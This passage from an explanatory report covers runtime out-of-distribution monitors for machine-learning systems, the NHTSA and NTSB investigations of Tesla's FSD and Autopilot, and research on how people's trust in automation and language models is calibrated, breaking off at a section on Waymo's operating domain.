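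| Images | Detector's mistakes | Images the OOD monitor rejected | Mistakes it let through | Mistakes the out-of-model-scope monitor let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 32.6% |

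With slight noise, the detector was still right about two-thirds of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them. With medium frosted blur, the detector made almost twice as many mistakes as usual, yet the monitor rejected no more images than it did when they were undamaged. The monitor's four measurements evidently detect noise far better than this sort of blur. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective on undamaged images, but it missed nearly all the mistakes that severe noise caused. Dario and colleagues think that disturbances that disrupt the detector also disrupt a monitor that depends on the detector's internal scores.

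The researchers argue that frequent rejections are acceptable when the damage is rare. That is reasonable for fog, which the written ODD excluded anyway, but a slightly noisy camera could deprive a crew of the system for a whole flight. They conclude that such monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, and more sophisticated ones might do better.

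### Confidence, and why it misleads

The oldest of the common detection methods uses the confidence that a classifier reports. For each class k, such as "pedestrian" or "signpost", the network calculates a score z_k. A formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The monitor rejects the input if the largest p_k is below a threshold. Suppose the scores are 6 for pedestrian, 2 for signpost and 1 for car. The confidence in "pedestrian" is then about 98 per cent, and the answer passes. If the scores are 2, 2 and 1, the top confidence is only 42 per cent, and a monitor with a threshold of 70 per cent rejects it.

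This works when the network gives similar scores to several of the classes it was trained on. But it can also assign a class with high confidence to an input that belongs to none of them. Dario and colleagues cite 2015 work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which networks labelled images with high confidence even though people could not recognise them.

The softmax formula is part of the cause. Its outputs must add up to 1 across the known classes, which don't include "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 differ by the same amounts as 6, 2 and 1, so they too give 98 per cent for "pedestrian", even though every score is five points lower and the picture matches all three classes less well.

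Training adds to the problem because it rewards the network for widening the gap between the scores of the right class and the others on training images, but does nothing to reduce confidence on images that never occur there. In many common networks, the scores also grow roughly in proportion to distance as an input moves far from the training data in a fixed direction. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the confidence in the higher one is 73 per cent. Ten times as far out, the scores might be 20 and 10, and the confidence 99.995 per cent. The confidence rises only because the network is extending a straight line into a region where it has no data.

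### Distance and energy

Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Raw pixels are poor material for this, because moving a pedestrian slightly to the left changes thousands of them. Engineers instead take the list of numbers, or features, that the network calculates shortly before its final scores. If f(x) is that list for a new image x, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

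D(x) = min over k of √[(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)]

Here μ_k is the average list of features for class k in training, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the image and the class average. With two unrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 4, an image that differs from the average by 3 on the first and 4 on the second has a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. The larger difference counts for less because that feature varies more. A simpler version, nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the closest few training images.

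A distance monitor can reject an input even when the network is confident about it. But it measures distance using features that the network learned for telling familiar classes apart. If a patient's drip stand activates the same features as a signpost and the network ignores the patient, the picture will lie close to ordinary signposts and the monitor will accept it.

Energy scores use the same numbers as softmax but keep the information about their overall level:

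E(x) = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input. The energy is about −6.0 for scores of 6, 2 and 1, and about −1.0 for scores of 1, −3 and −4. A monitor with a threshold of −3 would therefore accept the first input and reject the second, although softmax gives the top class a probability of 98 per cent in both cases. But if the scores grow as an input moves away from the training data, the energy falls, and a very strange input can look more familiar than an ordinary one.

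All of these methods need a threshold. Engineers often set it so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, which means the other 5 per cent trigger false alarms. The number of unfamiliar inputs the monitor catches then depends on what those inputs are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to an existing model's answers. The system gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and the method ensures that the set includes the right label at least, say, 90 per cent of the time.

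Engineers begin with n labelled cases that they did not use for training. For each, they calculate a score that measures how badly the model did:

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct label)

They sort these scores from smallest to largest and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. For a new input, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

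With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the engineers pick the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. If the model gives a new picture probabilities of 50 per cent for pedestrian, 35 per cent for signpost and 15 per cent for car, the set is "pedestrian or signpost", since both reach 30 per cent. The shuttle can then slow down whenever the set includes "pedestrian".

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets will then be large and unhelpful. It requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the first 90. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption behind an ordinary test score, but a change of setting breaks both. If all 99 cases come from dry days and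 the new one from a snowstorm, the new score is likely to be near the top of the ranking, and the 90 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90 per cent of the shuttle's trips are dry, prediction sets that include the right label 92 per cent of the time in dry weather and 72 per cent of the time in rain still include it 90 per cent of the time overall.

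Engineers can also use the ranking to build an alarm. They calculate the distance D for the calibration cases and for a new input, and then

p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as distant as the new input) / (n + 1)

If the alarm sounds whenever p is 0.05 or less, at most 5 per cent of exchangeable inputs will set it off. This limits false alarms without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. A passenger in the snow would want to know how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will catch, but the method gives no assurance about that.

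### What a detector cannot learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any training method could ensure that a system detects unfamiliar cases. They assumed that the training data contain only familiar cases, which is normal, since engineers can't collect examples of everything they haven't thought of. They called detection learnable if some method gets ever closer to the best detector available to it as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be. They proved that in general no method does this.

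One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose thin mist, which is inside the shuttle's domain, can produce the same grey picture as smoke, which is outside it. The best detector accepts such a picture if it shows smoke once in a hundred times, but rejects it if it shows smoke 99 times in a hundred. Training data without any smoke are identical in both situations, so collecting more doesn't help.

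Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that detection is not learnable when the number of possible inputs is infinite and the detectors are drawn from a family of limited flexibility, unless further conditions hold. Familiar data don't show how close unfamiliar cases may come to familiar ones.

Detection is learnable under narrower conditions. For example, it is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of detectors can draw any boundary between the two, as a sufficiently large neural network can. It is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases together fill a known, bounded range of inputs fairly evenly, and some detector of limited complexity separates them perfectly.

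A digital photograph technically meets the finiteness condition, because each of its three million numbers can take only 256 values. But the theorem guarantees success only as the training data grow without limit, and there are 256 to the power of three million possible pictures, far more than anyone could collect. A collision-avoidance system with five inputs is a more realistic candidate.

The result still allows good detectors for particular dangers. Engineers who know that the shuttle may meet smoke can collect pictures of smoke and train a detector on them. But no one can promise that a detector will recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, and a high benchmark score is evidence only about the kinds in that benchmark. Someone who tested the runway monitor on noise alone, for example, would have thought it nearly perfect at stopping mistakes.

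### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 per cent of a system's inputs lie outside its domain. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is genuine is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Of every million inputs, 10,000 lie outside the system's domain. The monitor catches 9,500 of them and misses 500. It also raises 49,500 false alarms on the 990,000 inputs inside the domain, so only 16 per cent of its 59,000 alarms are correct. That share falls as outside inputs become rarer, to about 0.2 per cent when they make up one input in 10,000.

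If 1 per cent of inputs come from outside the domain, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.96 per cent for half the alarms to be genuine. Engineers can lower the rate by moving the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more of the outside inputs. A better monitor could reduce both false alarms and misses.

A camera that records ten pictures a second takes a million in about 28 hours, so 49,500 false alarms in that time would mean about one every two seconds. No driver would put up with this, so engineers usually require several suspicious frames in a row before the system reacts. This removes alarms caused by random flicker, but it delays the response to real danger and does little to prevent alarms caused by harmless oddities that persist, such as an unusual road surface.

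The 500 misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If a certain kind of glare doesn't affect the monitor's measurements, the monitor will miss it nearly every time, and an average of 95 per cent won't show this.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after each one. A shuttle that slows to 10 km/h loses a few minutes a day, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A system can also respond wrongly to a correct alarm, as when a Waymo car detected a flooded road and drove on.

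### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

One of the few public records of such a monitor in millions of vehicles comes from Tesla. In its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain.

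With this change, Tesla introduced what the US regulator NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. It is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This runtime monitor has to assess the cameras largely from their own images.

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, under an order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

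By March 2026 the investigators had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was absent or came too late. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

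According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This doesn't mean it would have prevented those three crashes, and it would probably not have changed the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

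On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA wrote that the available data "raise concerns" about the system both as Tesla first deployed it and after the update. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

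These concerns are not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect". An engineering analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, as a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics explains, but it can also end without one.

The letter contains 24 requests, and many of them concern the quantities in the base-rate example. NHTSA asks for the number of true and false positives and negatives the monitor produced, the thresholds Tesla chose, and how many of the training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and then to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Other requests cover any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any resulting change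 in the number of dangers missed.

The agency also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A company might make such a change because too many alarms were false, but the letter does not establish that this was Tesla's reason.

NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. Radar penetrates fog and dust better than a camera, so it could detect a vehicle ahead and provide an independent check on the cameras. Nobody has publicly established that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

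Tesla has made bolder statements in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Even if it does, fog and dust are a different problem because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. The July letter also quotes posts in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in a whiteout. NHTSA asks whether such statements match what the system can do. A driver who believes them may learn that the system has limits only from the monitor's alert.

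Much of Tesla's reply to the investigators is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of its initial response. A later answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's answers to the 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the requests, including those about the crash records and "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in mid-October, describes the investigation as still under way.

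The nine incidents show that a monitor can be working as designed, as far as anyone has said, and still give no useful warning in ordinary conditions such as a low sun. They cannot be used to estimate how often the monitor fails, since investigators collected them because something had gone wrong, and the public documents do not record how many times the system noticed glare or fog and warned the driver in time.

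A monitor must detect that the system has left its domain early enough for the driver to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that its cameras cannot detect. A driver who takes three seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² will stop in 30 × 3 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 165 metres. An alert one second before impact would come only 30 metres from the stopped vehicle. For the driver to stop in time, the monitor has to detect the camera failure at least 165 metres away, and the three-second response time assumes that the driver is paying attention.

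## Whether people stop relying on a system at its limits

Many systems leave users to decide when to stop relying on them. A driver-assistance system may switch on wherever it detects painted lines, even though its manual restricts it to motorways. A language model writes just as fluently on questions it handles badly as on those it handles well. These arrangements are safe only if people trust a system less as it nears its limits and then stop using it.

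### How experience changes trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running counts, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The counts define a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, and the model's prediction of trust is the average of that curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Earlier research found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, so w_f is normally larger than w_s.

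Suppose a driver starts with a success count of 8 and a failure count of 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. Ten successes of weight 1 raise trust to 18/20, or 0.90. One failure of weight 4 then cuts it to 18/24, or 0.75. The driver needs 36 more successes to get back to 0.90, since (18 + 36)/(24 + 36) = 0.90.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' pictures. Software that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable flagged possible threats, and participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical counts and weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.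 The comparison slightly favours the new model, because they removed variables that the older ones normally use, such as how often a person intervenes.

Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did, but the model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four participants almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

If a system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust in the model settles at

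r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the weights above, trust in a system that works 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, so a person with these weights would trust a good system too little. Overtrust must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability never changes and that the user sees at once whether it succeeded. But the system's ability can change when a driver goes from a dry road into snow, and a doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis that nobody discovers for months.

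Long experience also makes trust slow to change. After 1,000 more successes, the driver who started with counts of 8 and 2 has a trust of 0.998, and one failure lowers it only to 0.994. If the system then stopped working altogether, trust would fall below one half only after 252 failures in a row. No real driver would wait that long, but *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, describes evidence that people's trust can change well after a system's trustworthiness does. The paper adds that most studies of changing trust have used systems of constant reliability, so researchers know least about how trust responds when reliability changes, as it does at the edge of a domain.

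Letting old experiences fade is one way to make the model more realistic. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) adds forgetting and drift to a Beta model. The tests used simulated drivers, so they show that the model can produce overtrust after repeated successes, but not that real drivers behave as it predicts.

A simple way to model forgetting is to shrink both counts by 1 per cent before each new experience. After a long run of successes, 23 failures in a row, instead of 252, are then enough to bring trust below one half. But the driver also forgets rare failures: after 300 uneventful trips, a failure that originally counted as 4 counts as only 0.2. A driver who had a scare in January may therefore have little of the resulting caution left by the following winter.

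### One score for every road

Suppose the one failure happened in snow and all the successes on dry roads. A driver who keeps a single score will trust the car less on dry roads, where it has never failed. Keeping separate counts for the two conditions, starting with 1 and 1 for snow, prevents this.

| | Single score | Separate score, dry | Separate score, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten successes on dry roads | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
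| After one failure in snow | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| After 36 more successes on dry roads | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The danger is in the last row, where the single score has returned to 0.90. The driver therefore trusts the car in snow as much as before the failure, although the car has never completed a trip in snow. With separate counts for dry roads and snow, dry trips don't restore the driver's trust in the car in snow, as calibration, resolution and specificity require.

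The drawback of separate counts is that each one starts almost empty, so a driver who kept one for every mix of weather, light and road type would have no useful experience of most of them. It would make more sense to let experience carry over in part, so that a failure in snow also lowers trust on ice. *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in teams of people and robots, cites a model by Soh and colleagues that predicts people's trust in robots across different tasks.

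Even a careful driver who keeps separate counts can be misled if the dangerous event is rare. Suppose a lane-keeping system cannot detect trucks that cross its path. Every trip on a road with junctions will count as a success until a truck crosses, so the driver's trust on such roads will keep rising even though none of those trips tested whether the system can detect a crossing truck.

### Experiments with wrong advice

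In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice contained no errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped, but errors in the advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it.

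Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions to discourage misplaced reliance on language models. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a model's advice modified by an intervention such as a disclaimer. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means both following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

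An invented example shows how overreliance can fall without any benefit. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get half of any group of them right. A user who always follows the model scores 70. A warning then makes the user reject 20 answers at random, of which 14 were right and 6 were wrong. The user now accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 30, which counts as less overreliance, but the score falls to 66 (56 correct answers accepted from the model plus 10 from the user). If 15 of the 20 rejected answers had been wrong, the score would have risen to 75 (65 plus 10). A warning has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a general disclaimer gives them no way to do so.

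Information about the particular answer is more promising. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging the answers' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

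Displaying a system's confidence works only if that confidence is reliable. Image classifiers can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, and displaying that confidence would encourage people to rely on them when they least should. Marusich and colleagues also note that this approach requires accurate confidence measures that people are able to use.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Participants did flight tasks by hand on a simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. Those whose automation had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation kept changing in reliability noticed more than four-fifths. People seem to have learned to stop checking when the automation performed steadily. A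 driver who has used a system every day for a year has had far longer to learn the same habit than the participants had in their laboratory sessions.

People also differ in how readily they over-rely on AI. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Swaroop and colleagues in which participants who relied too much on it in one set of tasks tended to do so again in the next. An average can therefore hide a group of users who need much stronger protection than the rest.

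### When a model looks better than it is

Two earlier studies examined what happens when a language model is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and others without AI. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it completed about 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better results.

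The researchers also designed a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those with GPT-4 alone and only 60 per cent for those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

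The task was designed to make GPT-4 fail, so the experiment does not measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, and a leading model of 2026 might well solve the case. But people will probably still accept wrong answers from AI after models stop making GPT-4's mistake. The consultants were skilled professionals who could do the task alone, and many still accepted a worse answer than they would have reached themselves. The result for the group given an introduction suggests that teaching people to use a tool can make them trust it more without teaching them where it fails.

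Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use what they have seen a model do to predict how it will handle new questions. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, in which participants saw whether one question had been answered correctly and judged what this implied about another. They then compared these expectations with how language models performed.

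People's expectations were predictable, but the models' abilities often didn't match them. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people had become too confident. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but the same inference is much less safe for a model whose skills don't come in the usual human order.

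Newer models make fewer mistakes but still do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI's research agents, for example, are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who had only watched them monitor training runs would expect far too much of their code. Rarer mistakes may also make over-reliance worse, since a user who sees one error in 100 answers has less reason to keep checking than one who sees one in five.

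### Two crashes in Florida

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that follows the traffic. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers. It examined two fatal crashes in which drivers used Autopilot on roads outside its stated operating conditions.

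On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles an hour hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. Each time the driver did enough to stop the warnings from escalating, and at one point the car went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting his hands.

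The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can join only by slip roads, but the road at Williston had junctions. The NTSB calls such written instructions "soft constraints" and concluded that the driver either didn't know about them or didn't heed them.

The car's software used the type of road to decide how fast Autopilot could go, but not whether the driver could use it. Earlier in the trip, on a road without a central divider, it limited Autopilot to 5 miles an hour above the speed limit. On the divided road where the crash happened, it allowed speeds of up to 90 miles an hour.

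The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for a better way to check drivers' attention, since a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first warning. Above 45 miles an hour on the roads Tesla preferred for Autopilot, the limit became two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. After three warnings, automatic steering became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use automatic steering on any road with adequate lane markings.

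A similar crash happened on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping at the stop sign, and a Tesla Model 3 hit its trailer at 69 miles an hour. The driver had bought the car less than three months earlier and took the same route to work every day. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but the five miles of road around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways.

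Better-timed warnings would not have helped. The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no force on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, Autopilot would have given its first warning after about 25 seconds. Even a warning after 15 seconds, as required by a UN regulation that NTSB had described in its Williston report, would have come too late. The collision-avoidance systems did not react either, because Tesla had not designed them for crossing traffic.

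Tesla told NTSB that limits on the operational design domain (ODD) are "not applicable" to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time gives this argument some support. But SAE's classification gives Level 2 systems a limited ODD as well, and Tesla's own manual listed one. Tesla's argument also relies on drivers paying attention when they rarely need to intervene, and the experiments on complacency suggest that people do this badly.

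NTSB said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Tesla had contributed by not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and criticised NHTSA for having no method of checking that carmakers imposed such limits. In response to the earlier recommendation, NHTSA had said it had no current plans to develop such a method and would act if it found a defect.

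### The recall and its review

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot on a much larger scale. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
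- In 145 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA notes that drivers in the crashes on slippery roads were using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, so these crashes bear most directly on whether people respect a stated limit. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing so much of the driving but had weak checks on the driver, which left "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

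The summary does not compare these figures with the distance driven, so we cannot tell from them how often drivers misuse Autopilot or whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. The figures do show that the Florida drivers were not isolated cases.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States to update their software, but the update did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the changes. Off the highway, the car would check the driver's attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights and other traffic controls. It would also monitor drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and some models would show larger warnings. Drivers whom the system repeatedly forced out of Autopilot would lose access to it for a week. A new setting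 would make it clearer when automatic steering had switched off.

NHTSA opened a review of the recall on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in updated cars, including crashes of all three types from the investigation. Nine were frontal collisions. The agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners of existing cars had to turn on the new setting themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving.

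By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Software updates can reach nearly every owner, an advantage over recalls that require a visit to a garage. But the figure measures only how many cars have the update. To learn whether the update reduced crashes, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without it. Even a clear fall in the crash rate might not be due to this update alone, because Tesla had also released others aimed at some of the same crashes.

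### Training, uncertainty displays and lock-outs

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce, and written instructions are its simplest form, but the evidence for it is weak. The Williston driver's manual had 16 warnings in its section on driver assistance. The doctors had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the advice was wrong, and the consultants who were given an introduction to GPT-4 did worse than those who weren't. Better training might let people practise on cases where the system fails, so that they learn what to expect from it in different conditions. That takes more time than reading a manual, and the lessons go out of date when the software changes.

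Displaying uncertainty has better support, as the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues shows, and it lets people keep using the system where it works. Marusich and colleagues also cite evidence that alerting people when they seem to rely on a system too much or too little helps them adjust. Such warnings demand extra attention and produce false alarms, and they fail whenever the system is confidently wrong. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's warnings in poor visibility concerns a failure of this kind. Drivers also have far less time than doctors to think about a warning.

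When people have time, a stronger version is to make them think before they can follow the machine. Software can ask users to decide first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. Marusich and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures improved decisions, though people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Kunar and colleagues found that people using computer-aided detection missed fewer targets when they searched the image themselves before seeing the computer's suggestions. These measures slow people down, and speed is often the reason for using the system. They are practical for a radiologist reading a scan but not for a driver using a lane-keeping system, who would have to steer through every bend before getting help.

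A technical lock-out takes the decision away from the user. If Autopilot had been unavailable on roads with cross traffic, neither Florida driver could have used it where he crashed, however much he trusted it. Both might still have crashed through inattention while driving by hand, and no trial has compared drivers with and without such a restriction. The main arguments for a lock-out are the design of the system and how often softer measures have failed. The NTSB says current Level 2 systems can already determine whether a road suits their ODD, so the extra equipment should cost little.

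Drivers would bear more of the burden, because they would lose the system on roads where it often works well, and some of them might have been safer with it. A lock-out also depends on detecting the limit. The software can use a map to identify a road with junctions before the car reaches it, but it may not detect that glare has blinded the cameras. A hospital can block a language model's access to its prescribing system, but no simple rule can block every question that the model will answer wrongly.

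The choice should therefore depend on what software can check. Where it can identify a dangerous condition easily and reliably, such as an unsuitable type of road, a lock-out is the best option, and the user's judgement adds little protection. Software often can't tell when a question is too unfamiliar for a language model, so organisations have to rely on displays of uncertainty and on people who reach their own answer before seeing the system's. If a mistake would be serious and neither method works well enough, the organisation should not use the system for that task.

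## Whether limits can be redrawn fast enough

Because Waymo owns all of its robotaxis and they have no drivers who might ignore a warning, it can keep the whole fleet out of a condition its cars can't handle within hours of finding it. Its record from November 2025 to November 2026 is therefore a favourable test of whether a company can redraw an operating domain fast enough. In that year Waymo widened its domain, narrowed it, restored part of it and then stopped carrying passengers on freeways altogether.

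Much of the record comes from recall filings. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, US law requires it to send NHTSA a report that describes the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. If the defect is in software, the remedy is usually an update, and the cars can often stay in service while engineers write it.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

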